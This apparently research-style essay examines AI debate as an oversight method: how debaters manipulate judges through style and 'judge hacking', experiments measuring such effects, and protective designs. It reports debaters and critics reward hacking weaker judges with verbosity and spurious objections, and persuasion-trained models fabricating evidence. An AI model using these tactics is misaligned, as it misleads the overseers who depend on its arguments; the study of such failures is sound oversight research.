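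A penalty also requires someone to establish that an allegation was false. Alice can manipulate the judge even when she is arguing for the right answer, so knowing that answer isn't enough. Researchers could give one group of judges Alice's actual speeches and another group the same arguments in plain wording. The difference between the groups' average ratings would estimate the bias her wording caused. Researchers would need to do this only for a sample of debates.

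A judge could learn from the same audits how often Bob's allegations are true, and so how much to discount Alice's rating. But the debaters keep changing as they train. If allegations sometimes help Bob and carry no penalty, training will favour a Bob who makes one in every debate. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the judge learns nothing from an allegation, and a discount based on earlier debates will be too large. The judge would have to keep updating the percentages, or the researchers would have to stop training the debaters before measuring them.

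### Should catching a lie win the debate?

A rule proposed in forum discussion of debate would limit the value of an allegation by not letting a debater win just for catching a lie. Suppose Alice defends the right answer with three sound arguments and an invented statistic. If Bob, her opponent, could win by exposing the statistic, the wrong answer would prevail, and training would teach him to look for slips instead of addressing the question. Under the rule, the judge disregards the statistic and decides on the remaining arguments.

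However, the rule makes lying less risky, because Alice loses only the benefit of the lie if Bob catches it and keeps that benefit if he doesn't. Irving and colleagues instead favor having the judge punish exposed misconduct, even if the outcome of the debate then fails to answer the question. They also want a flaw in one argument to be enough to defeat a debater, because otherwise Alice could win by making more points than Bob has room to answer.

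This conflict arises because the verdict has two uses. Someone who needs an answer now can still rely on three sound arguments after a fourth proves false, but in training, a lie that goes unpenalized will recur. One could separate the two uses by choosing the answer on the remaining evidence and lowering Alice's reward because she lied. In one protocol from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the AI judge's instructions concern only the answer: it must decide solely whether Alice's original solution is correct and ignore persuasive language. The instruction to ignore persuasive language requires the judge to correct for an influence without indicating how strong it is, but a judge that checks the solution has less need for that correction.

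Another forum suggestion covers the extreme case in which Bob urges the judge to stop reading Alice altogether. The judge would stop at once and pick the winner at random, giving Bob a 25% chance. This discourages false alarms from a debater who expects to win more than 25% of the time, but not from one who expects to win only 20%. The objection is that Alice would win 75% of the debates in which Bob caught her manipulating the judge, so manipulation would be a good strategy.

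### Evidence instead of a warning

The best reply for defenders of debate is that Bob can give the judge a fact about Alaska instead of asking him to correct for Alice's description of it. If Bob shows that every hotel there is full, the judge can reject Alaska without knowing how much the description swayed him. This is correction by recomputation, as when the wine judge rescores a bottle blind. The judge would have to guess how far he had been swayed if Bob said only that Alice had made Alaska sound more appealing than it is.

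In an example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI judge had to decide whether a program solved a coding contest problem. Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's three sample inputs and one trivial case, and wrongly accepted the program. In the debate, a critic argued that the program failed for a particular type of network. The judge worked through the argument, made up a test that neither debater had run, and rejected the program. It did not have to trust the critic, because it could trace the test itself. Elasky and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate a success, and they also describe critics that failed.

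Counter-evidence also changes Bob's incentives, because if he proposes a test and it doesn't show the error he predicted, the result counts against him. A false allegation about the judge's mind is otherwise hard to disprove. The premise that lies are harder to tell than to refute is therefore more plausible for claims about programs or prime numbers than for claims about undue influence.

The method depends on Bob knowing something the judge doesn't and being able to put it in a form the judge can check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. A dishonest debater may also present what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can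 find with the time and computing power available. Bob may then be sure that the conclusion is false but have nothing to show the judge except a warning.

Vague wording causes a similar difficulty, since Alice can change what she says she meant when Bob attacks her claim. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that debaters in earlier human experiments won by using ambiguous language. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020. Bob can question a saved copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, which can't adapt its answer to the later attack. If the copy's definition contradicts Alice's present one, Bob can show the judge both. Human debaters have no saved copies, so experiments with people can only approximate the method.

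### When the judge's errors are systematic

A judge who sometimes misreads a sentence makes random errors, and researchers can reduce their effect by asking him again or asking other people. Systematic errors recur in the same circumstances, so debaters can learn to create those circumstances. UK AISI calls systematic human error a major problem for the correctness of debate, and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among its sources. It treats designing a system that copes with such error as an engineering problem, and asks whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one is pointing out the other's flaws.

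Cognitive scientists have begun to describe this problem in terms close to Wilson and Brekke's. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that anchoring and context effects "contaminate" the human feedback that trains AI systems, and ask how to correct for them. *AI alignment is a human problem*, also by Voudouris and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The others include limited attention and a lack of the expertise needed to verify an answer.

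In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist at UK AISI, applied the idea to debate and argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues summarise a later paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the argument. "Judge hacking" is their name for exploiting the biases and prior beliefs on which human judgment relies. They argue that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and that the field urgently needs other solutions. In a recursive protocol, debaters break a claim into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can decide, and they choose which of the smaller claims he sees. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to know how a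 judge performs on the worst claims debaters can steer him to, which an average over typical claims does not show.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of ordinary questions. If debaters make half of their debates depend on a question from the remaining 1%, he will decide those debates wrongly, even though his judgment is no worse than before. Debaters can learn to find such questions during training without anyone intending it. Carro and colleagues mention experiments in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

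In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, by then at UK AISI, proposed a protocol that tolerates some systematic error. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of the judge's answers being right. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

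Unlike an allegation of manipulation, this doesn't require the judge to believe that he is biased or to correct anything. Bob also has a limited number of rejections, so using one where the judge was right leaves fewer for where the judge was wrong. To enforce the limit, Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Researchers ask Cliff which questions he would reject, and test him on a random sample to check that he doesn't reject too many.

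Researchers also have to decide which set of questions to sample from. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask him and on far more of the questions trained debaters ask him. Researchers can observe the debaters' questions but may not know the distribution of questions people normally ask. Irving concedes that a low error rate on normal questions does not make the protocol safe.

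In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Failing that, researchers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much error the protocol can guard against while remaining useful, which may be less than the judge makes.

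Wei Dai also suspected that the protocol gives Bob too much power. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular drug is safe. Questions that bear on that drug make up far less than 1% of the questions people ask, so if Bob chooses his rejections after he learns the topic, he can replace all the judge's answers about the drug and stay within his limit. Alice would then lose even if she was right and the judge had made no errors.

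## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Anyone designing a debate protocol that tolerates a judge's errors has to assume how often the judge makes them, and experiments with human judges offer some evidence. Researchers have had several hundred people judge debates between AI systems, mostly to test whether debate makes people more accurate. One team also rewrote some speeches to see whether rhetoric could change the verdict. No published experiment appears to have warned human judges that a debater was manipulating them, or had the opposing debater make that accusation, so the evidence on warnings is indirect.

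### Does hearing both sides help?

In the earliest experiments, in 2022, people wrote short debates about a long text, and reading them did not make judges significantly more accurate about it. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the AI debaters could read the text, and human judges were up to 88% accurate. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. That result is only limited reassurance about manipulation, because the debaters could cite verified quotations, and a persuasive debater may mainly have been one that found the right passage.

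For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which judges already had views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about it. In the debates, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 sessions with a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

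Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but about half of that difference came from the adviser making them less accurate. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. The difference between the two groups was also not significant in a model that accounted for each person judging several claims.

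When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave up the right answer in about half of 140 sessions. Overall, mainstream judges who started out right changed their minds in about 36% of sessions with one adviser and 13% of debates. An opposing debater seems to protect judges from being talked out of a right answer, at least when both debaters bring evidence.

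Carro and colleagues studied questions on which most people have weaker beliefs. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built supersonic aircraft may also believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people heard a single advocate, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

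The figure of 57.6% is less impressive than the rise. With 92 people, its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The judges also started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy too. The published percentages allow a better test, comparing how often people gave up a wrong answer with how often they gave up a right one.

| What people heard | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
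|---|---|---|
| A debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| One advocate | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people gave up wrong answers about three times as readily as right ones. If they had changed their answers at random, the two rates would have been the same, so they were responding to something connected with the truth. After hearing one advocate, people changed their minds more often but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average confidence also rose more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

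These experiments show that debaters can change a person's mind by supplying facts, which is different from a judge removing mental contamination. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never flew doesn't want to keep that belief out of his judgment, and he drops it when he learns about Concorde. The experiments don't show whether a judge can resist a debater's style.

### Four ways to manipulate a judge

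Liu and colleagues tested this with detective stories. Their judges read only a debate, in which two AI debaters accused different suspects. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. One debater accused Fiona Duncan, who took it, and the other accused the innocent Colonel Barrow. Each debater described the scene, made an argument and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story.

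The researchers started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four manipulative styles, sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four ordinary ones. In the final sample, 369 people each judged one debate and received a $0.50 bonus if they identified the culprit.

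| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards the manipulated side, in percentage points | Judges who identified both the side and the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in its opening | 9.2 | 8% |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning | 7.1 | 8% |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | 8% |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length than necessary | 11.1 | 21% |

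Across all four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four effects was significant on its own, since each was estimated from about 75 judges of manipulated debates, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that this mixture of styles can sway judges, but it doesn't show that jargon alone can, or that length works better than fallacies.

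Some of the shift may have been legitimate. Liu and colleagues lengthened speeches by adding a supporting reason, and a judge who finds three reasons better than two has not necessarily made a mistake. The other styles mostly kept the same content, so this objection applies mainly to verbosity.

The researchers also selected manipulations that worked on AI judges. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the average effect of padding or jargon. They may be closer to what a trained debater would achieve, because training also keeps whatever works. But because the selection used AI judges, it may have excluded some manipulations that work only on people.

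### Where the 8.6 points came from

The average conceals a large difference between the two speakers.

| Debate | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimate of 8.6 is half the gap between the last two rows:

(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6.

Compared with the ordinary debates, the second speaker gained 21.1 points from manipulation and the first speaker lost 3.9, which again averages to a gain of 8.6. Manipulation may work better for whoever speaks last, or the first speaker may already have had most of the votes it could get. But only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, and the true figure in the first row could be as low as 60%, in which case manipulation helped both speakers by similar amounts.

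Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Running every story in both orders would show which explanation is right. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour the second speaker.

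Even without manipulation, only 37 of the 72 judges (51%) found the culprit. They were close to guessing, unlike the judges in the COVID-19 experiments. One possible reason is that detective stories are written to make an innocent person look guilty, and the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most as the rival. Rhetoric may have more influence when the evidence leaves a judge undecided, so the effect could be smaller in a debate where one side has a decisive fact.

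### Did the judges notice?

After the judges gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them how noticeable any biased debating had been. Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, 164 (55%) reported noticing at least some. Eighty-eight (30%) named the side that was manipulating them as the more biased, and 33 (11%) also identified how it was doing so.

The 30% is a share of all judges, including those who had noticed nothing and so never saw the question about sides. The others could name either side or answer "both about equally", "neither" or "not sure". The 30% therefore shouldn't be compared with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Of the 164 judges who saw the question, 54% named the manipulated side. We can't tell how good that is without knowing how many of the remaining 76 named the wrong side and how many named no side. If all 76 named the wrong side, the judges did barely better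 than chance. If only a few did, the judges who named a side were usually right.

The ordinary debates give a clearer sign of poor detection, because 49% of their judges also reported biased debating. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a judge expects manipulation in 30% of debates. Once he has the impression that someone argued in a biased way, the probability becomes

(0.30 × 0.552) / (0.30 × 0.552 + 0.70 × 0.486) = 0.33.

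His own impression has given him almost no information. Even Bob, who was unreliable in that example but whose allegations raised the probability to 39%, would be a better source.

Judges who named the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Each side was the manipulated one about equally often, so without any manipulation it would have won about half the votes. Perhaps the judges who named it recognised the manipulation and discounted it. If so, the 48% suggests that they corrected by roughly the right amount. But with only 88 people, the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower, so they may have undercorrected or overcorrected.

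The same numbers also support an explanation in which no judge corrected for bias. Of the 123 judges who voted against the manipulated side, 37% called it the more biased one, compared with 24% of the 174 who voted for it. Judges who had just rejected a side's case could easily name that side when asked which seemed biased, so disbelief may have produced the perception of bias. The ordinary debates could help test this. If judges in those debates also tended to call the side they voted against biased, the verdict would be shaping the perception even when there was no manipulation to notice.

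Asking judges about bias before the verdict would have established the order of events, but it would also have put every judge on guard, which Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided. Their experiment therefore measures how well judges do when they have to notice a manipulation themselves, and it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a warning.

Naming the manipulated side did not make judges better at finding the culprit. They were right 52% of the time, and the other judges 51%. This is expected when manipulation supports the right answer as often as the wrong one.

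Judges who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate were just as likely as other judges to vote for the side that exploited it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). This fits the research on the bias blind spot.

### What the judges said they relied on

Of the judges who explained their verdicts, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 77% of them were right, compared with 46% of the other 186. Most of that advantage came from the necklace story, in which the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence found the culprit, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. A debater can therefore help a judge by pointing to a decisive clue if the story has one.

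Judges who relied on physical evidence could still side with the manipulator, as 31 of 45 did. They could do so and still be correct, because the manipulated side was often right. In the necklace debates, one judge said the case against Colonel Barrow was more persuasive because Barrow's baggy suit had large pockets. Liu and colleagues had lengthened the speeches on that side, but the judge didn't mention their length. He may have been right about what persuaded him, but a plausible explanation doesn't show that he was, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons for choosing among identical stockings.

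Only nine judges based their verdicts on a contradiction in somebody's story or testimony. Eight of them had read manipulated debates, and only two of those eight sided with the manipulator. The researchers suggest that attending to logical structure may protect a judge. This is worth testing, but eight people are too few to establish it, and all nine had read the quarterback story, one of the easier ones.

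### Why both results can be true

Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared different versions of a debate. A debate can therefore make judges more accurate and still reward manipulation. For example, an honest debate could raise accuracy from 41% to 58%, and manipulation could still move verdicts by 9 points towards whoever uses it.

| Who manipulates | Accuracy after the debate |
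|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| The debater with the right answer | 67% |
| The debater with the wrong answer | 49% |

If each debater manipulates the judge in half of the debates, the average accuracy is still 58%. A researcher who only compares answers before and after the debate would see a 17-point gain and would not detect the manipulation. If the debater with the wrong answer always manipulates and the other never does, accuracy falls to 49%, which is still better than with no debate but loses more than half of the gain. These figures come from different experiments and are only illustrative.

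Manipulation also matters for training, even when it leaves judges' accuracy unchanged. Under the same scoring, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an increase of 8.6 percentage points in a debater's win rate raises its expected score by about 0.17, whichever answer it defends. Training on these verdicts would therefore reward both honest and dishonest debaters for padding and jargon.

The debaters in the more encouraging experiments had little reason to manipulate anyone, because Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues each used an existing model without training it to win. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the debaters' methods, both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the cases and rarely found appeals to empathy or attempts to build rapport. Judges may have done well because the debaters mostly gave them facts. Debaters trained for many rounds on human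 verdicts might argue differently.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some idea of how a debater could learn to exploit a judge's bias, although its judge was a weaker AI model and the subject was mathematics. The researchers trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. With no limit on length, the critic wrote much longer objections and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. It learned to be verbose from the reward, without the instruction that Liu and colleagues had to give their debaters.

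Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length. The judge then stayed about as accurate throughout training, whereas without a critic it became steadily easier to fool. But the limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly, which is a drawback when the judge needs the explanation.

### Groups of judges

One possible remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority's answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

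A majority vote helps when judges are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If all three judges fall for the same manipulation, their vote is no better than one judge's verdict. The debates in this experiment contained no planted manipulation, so the results don't show that voting protects a group against it.

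Weighting judges' votes by confidence could backfire by giving manipulated judges more influence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. Among the detective-story judges, however, those who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. With each additional point of confidence, their odds of siding with the manipulator rose by an estimated 19%, though this result was only just significant.

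Discussion did not help people judge debates more accurately. In one experiment, 127 judges talked in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may take agreement as a sign that they were right, even when the others started from the same mistake.

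Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already had most of the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. The researchers also added false general beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4's instructions. Its accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a single advocate's argument, the reverse of what happened with people.

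Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer after the debate gave it up in 26% of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up in 18%. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges with different models and personal backgrounds from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because these panels mixed both models and backgrounds, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered.

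### The missing test of an opponent's warning

The case for debate rests on Bob exposing what Alice is doing, but he had no chance to do so in the manipulated debates. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so a debater whose opponent had switched to legal jargon was still answering the plain version. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of the effect of manipulation when the opponent doesn't respond to it.

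There is a little evidence about how more information might help judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro and colleagues, proposes telling human judges when AI debaters are most persuasive, in the hope of improving their verdicts. This is not a result, and the warning would come from the researchers rather than an opponent.

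Debaters could make false allegations of manipulation. The study of mathematical debates summarises work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Nobody has shown that this happens with human judges or with allegations of manipulation.

The detective debates would suit an experiment because researchers know which side manipulated the judge and have an ordinary version for comparison. They could add the same allegation to Bob's rebuttal in both versions, so that it is true in one and false in the other. Suppose judges chose Alice at the following rates.

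| | Bob makes no allegation | Bob alleges manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues plainly | 50% | 44% |
| Alice manipulates | 59% | 50% |

In these invented results, a true allegation removes the manipulation's effect exactly, but Alice also loses 6 points when the allegation is false. Two thirds of the correction therefore occurs whether or not she manipulated anyone. A researcher who tested only manipulated debates would miss this and call the warning a complete success.

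To have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point effect of a true allegation, an experiment like this would need roughly 500 judges in each group. To have the same chance of detecting that a true allegation has 3 points more effect than a false one, it would need almost 9,000 in each. Stronger manipulations or more specific allegations might produce larger differences and so require fewer judges.

The researchers should also include debates in which Bob spends the same number of words on evidence instead of complaining about Alice's jargon. Complaining leaves him less room to mention the heel marks in the carpet, which the judge may need more.

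## Ways to protect a judgment without correcting it

Psychologists use the term "exposure control" for keeping biasing information from reaching a judge, so that nothing has to be corrected. For example, a judge who never reads jargon that could bias them doesn't need a warning about it. Wilson and his co-authors preferred exposure control to correcting a judgment afterward.

Wilson and colleagues devoted part of their 2002 chapter to the ways people try to protect their minds from unwanted influences. Ms. Green, the law partner who wonders whether race coloured her view of Mr. Jones, could try to protect hers at five stages:

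- exposure control: she assesses candidates' written work with the names removed;
- preparation: before the interview, she studies his record so that a first impression will count for less;
- resistance: during the interview, she tries to stop an unfair impression from forming;
- remediation: afterwards, she raises her rating to make up for the bias she suspects;
- behaviour control: she keeps her low opinion but abstains when the partners vote.

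Remediation, the correction examined so far, requires every condition in Wilson and Brekke's chain. Resistance requires her to notice the influence while it is happening. Abstaining spares her from working out the direction and size of the bias, but the partners lose everything else she learned about him. Exposure control doesn't depend on her self-knowledge, because the influence never reaches her. Wistrich and colleagues quote the 2002 chapter's warning that people who underrate contamination may design decision systems that are bound to produce biased judgments.

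### Someone has to decide what the judge may see

In an American jury trial, the judge can examine disputed evidence in private and keep it from the jurors, but he can't shield himself from it when he decides a case without a jury. In one of Wistrich and colleagues' experiments, trial judges learned how much a plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks and then set the damages. A high demand raised their awards and a low one reduced them, even though the demand was inadmissible.

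Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not decide the same case. Two judges could share each case, one ruling on the merits and the other handling everything else, but both would have to learn the case. Under the opposite policy, one judge handles a case from start to finish. A committee of New York lawyers credited that policy with cutting a federal court's civil caseload by nearly 40% in three years.

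Hiding information sometimes has little benefit. In another of the experiments, 9 of 51 trial judges (18%) convicted a robbery suspect on weak evidence. Another 53 judges also read his confession and ruled it inadmissible because the police had ignored his requests for a lawyer, and 11 of them (21%) convicted him. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 30 percentage points but could easily have missed one of 10. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges may have compensated for having read the confession by demanding more certainty before convicting, which would be a successful correction.

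People may also fill a gap in their information with guesses. If a court won't say whether a defendant has insurance, for example, jurors may assume that he does and award more. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* examines how jurors' expectations about the consequences of a verdict may affect it, and compares withholding information with providing it and explaining how to use it. *Provisional Assumptions*, a law review article, proposes telling jurors to assume that the defendant has no insurance. They may find it easier to make a definite assumption than to suppress a thought.

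Information hidden from a judge may be relevant as well as misleading. Suppose that a passage in Alice's speech biases the judge's rating by 10 points but also contains evidence, and that without this evidence his rating would typically be wrong by 15 points. He is then better off reading the passage despite the bias. Whoever decides whether to remove the passage has to estimate both numbers, so exposure control still requires someone other than the judge to know how large the bias is. That person may have records and comparisons that the judge lacks.

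### Blind assessment

Some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen, so the panel hears them without seeing them. The screen keeps a musician's appearance from influencing the judgment, and no panel member has to notice a bias, want to remove it or estimate its size.

In an experiment reported on ChoralNet, a site for choral musicians, novices and experts tried to guess the winners of music competitions. With sound alone, or with sound and video, they were right about 33% of the time or slightly less, which is no better than chance. With silent video they were right about 46–53% of the time. The competitions' judges had heard the music, but their decisions seem to have followed something visible on stage. The experiment didn't test judging from behind a screen, so it doesn't show that blind panels choose better musicians. Stage presence may also be part of what a competition ought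 to reward.

The person who posted these figures runs auditions and reported getting better with practice at compensating for personal biases, but introspection can't confirm that. The person also argued that sound and skill alone are not always the best basis for a school audition, which is a reasonable objection to using a screen.

Style and evidence are harder to separate in a written debate because they share the same sentences. Someone would have to delete or rewrite passages before the judge read them, perhaps with an AI model that restates each speech in plain words. In the detective-story debates, a rewriter that restored every speech to its plain version would have prevented the 8.6-point shift, even among judges who noticed nothing. Such rewriting is still a proposal, as is using a third AI system to flag or withhold claims likely to exploit a bias.

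A rewriter could also do harm by dropping a qualification that matters or making a muddled argument look clearer than it is. Debaters in training would learn which phrases survive the rewriting, and a biased AI rewriter could affect every verdict.

Developers could instead train the debaters to manipulate less. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this approach with one-sided persuasion. Small AI models played the prosecutor in historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey and earned a reward for moving an AI juror towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, the smaller of two models shifted the juror's belief by 0.86 on a 0-to-1 scale, up from 0.49. Invented claims also rose from about one per case to more than six.

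Another AI model then audited the speeches for 11 forbidden tactics, including misrepresentation and threats. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining a reward penalty for these tactics with guidance for the prosecutors and some clean examples to learn from. Training them to recognise fabrications did not reliably help on its own.

The auditor could identify invented evidence because each case came with a fixed list of facts. Deciding which styles of argument are illegitimate is harder. Wei and colleagues class anchoring as an acceptable tactic, while Liu and colleagues used it as one of their four manipulations. The two teams may define anchoring slightly differently, but anyone who penalises manipulation has to decide which tactics count as manipulation.

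### Criteria fixed before the arguments are read

A judge who decides what matters after reading a debate can, without realising it, give the most weight to whatever favours the side he already prefers. He can prevent this by committing beforehand to give evidence 60 points, logic 20 and replies to objections 20. This works even if he never notices his preference. But the preference can still affect how he scores each category. For example, one debater's polished prose may persuade him that her evidence deserves 50 of the 60 points when it deserves 40.

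Wistrich and colleagues propose something similar for damages that are hard to put a figure on, such as compensation for pain. A schedule of typical awards would give trial judges a sensible starting point. It would still anchor the judges, but to a figure based on wide agreement instead of one that a lawyer chose to help a client. Wistrich and colleagues did not test this proposal.

Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before giving a verdict. They note that checklists and structured methods have made trial judges' decisions more consistent with one another. This is encouraging, but judges who share a bias can agree and all be wrong. No one has tested the suggestion with human judges of AI debates. Liu and colleagues did find that people who relied on physical evidence were right more often, but this supports the suggestion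 only weakly, because most of the advantage came from one story.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed AI judges to follow each point of conflict, look for contradictions, note unanswered arguments and disregard presentation. A debater's style can't easily influence a judge who is checking whether the opponent answered an argument. Disregarding presentation, however, is a correction, and it raises the usual problem of how much to correct. The study was about debaters' confidence in winning, so it doesn't show whether these instructions made the judges less biased.

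A stricter design would give one judge a bare list of each side's factual claims and sources, and have another judge rate the wording of the speeches. Only the first judge's scores would decide the winner, though the second judge's scores could determine penalties for manipulation. This would prevent good prose from raising the score for evidence, but the list might leave out the reasoning that connects one fact to another.

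### Considering the evidence afresh

Someone who has already read a manipulative speech can set aside their rating and form a new one from the evidence. They have to suspect a bias and care enough to start again, but they don't need to know the bias's direction or size.

No experiment seems to have directly compared making a fresh judgment with trying to subtract the bias. The closest evidence comes from Clayton and colleagues, whose detailed fact-check worked better than a standard debriefing, though this may be partly because participants had to tick a box.

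Rereading the same debate protects a judgment less well than avoiding the biasing information in the first place. Wistrich and colleagues explain that information can activate a schema, an organising idea that guides what a person notices and how he interprets it. Someone who has come to see Colonel Barrow as the necklace thief may reread the description of his baggy suit and again think of large pockets. Telling him that the speech was manipulative doesn't remove that idea. A new judge who reads only a plain version would be safer, but this requires a second person to judge and someone to write the plain version.

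A judge of AI debates could first try a method that takes less effort. After an allegation of manipulation, he would write down the evidence for each answer without consulting his earlier rating, then decide again. Nobody appears to have tested this with debates, but researchers could test it with the detective stories by comparing the second verdicts with those of people who had read the unmanipulated version.

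### Changing the order and adding judges

Researchers can cancel some biases without measuring them first. Suppose that speaking first adds 10 points to a debater's rating and speaking second takes off 10. If Alice deserves 55, judges who hear her first will give her 65 on average and judges who hear her second will give her 45. The average of the two groups is 55, and half the difference between them is the size of the order effect. No judge has to know that the effect exists. Each order needs its own judges, because someone who has already heard the debate can't judge it fresh in the other order. The biases cancel only if the effect is equally large in both directions.

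Experiments with debates already use this kind of balancing. Carro and colleagues ran each of their 100 pairs of statements in both argument orders, for a total of 200 debates. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) had each debater argue both sides of a question and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend. These precautions protect the researchers' averages, but a judge who reads one debate in one order is still exposed to the effect of that order. Protecting a single verdict therefore requires different judges to read the debate in each order.

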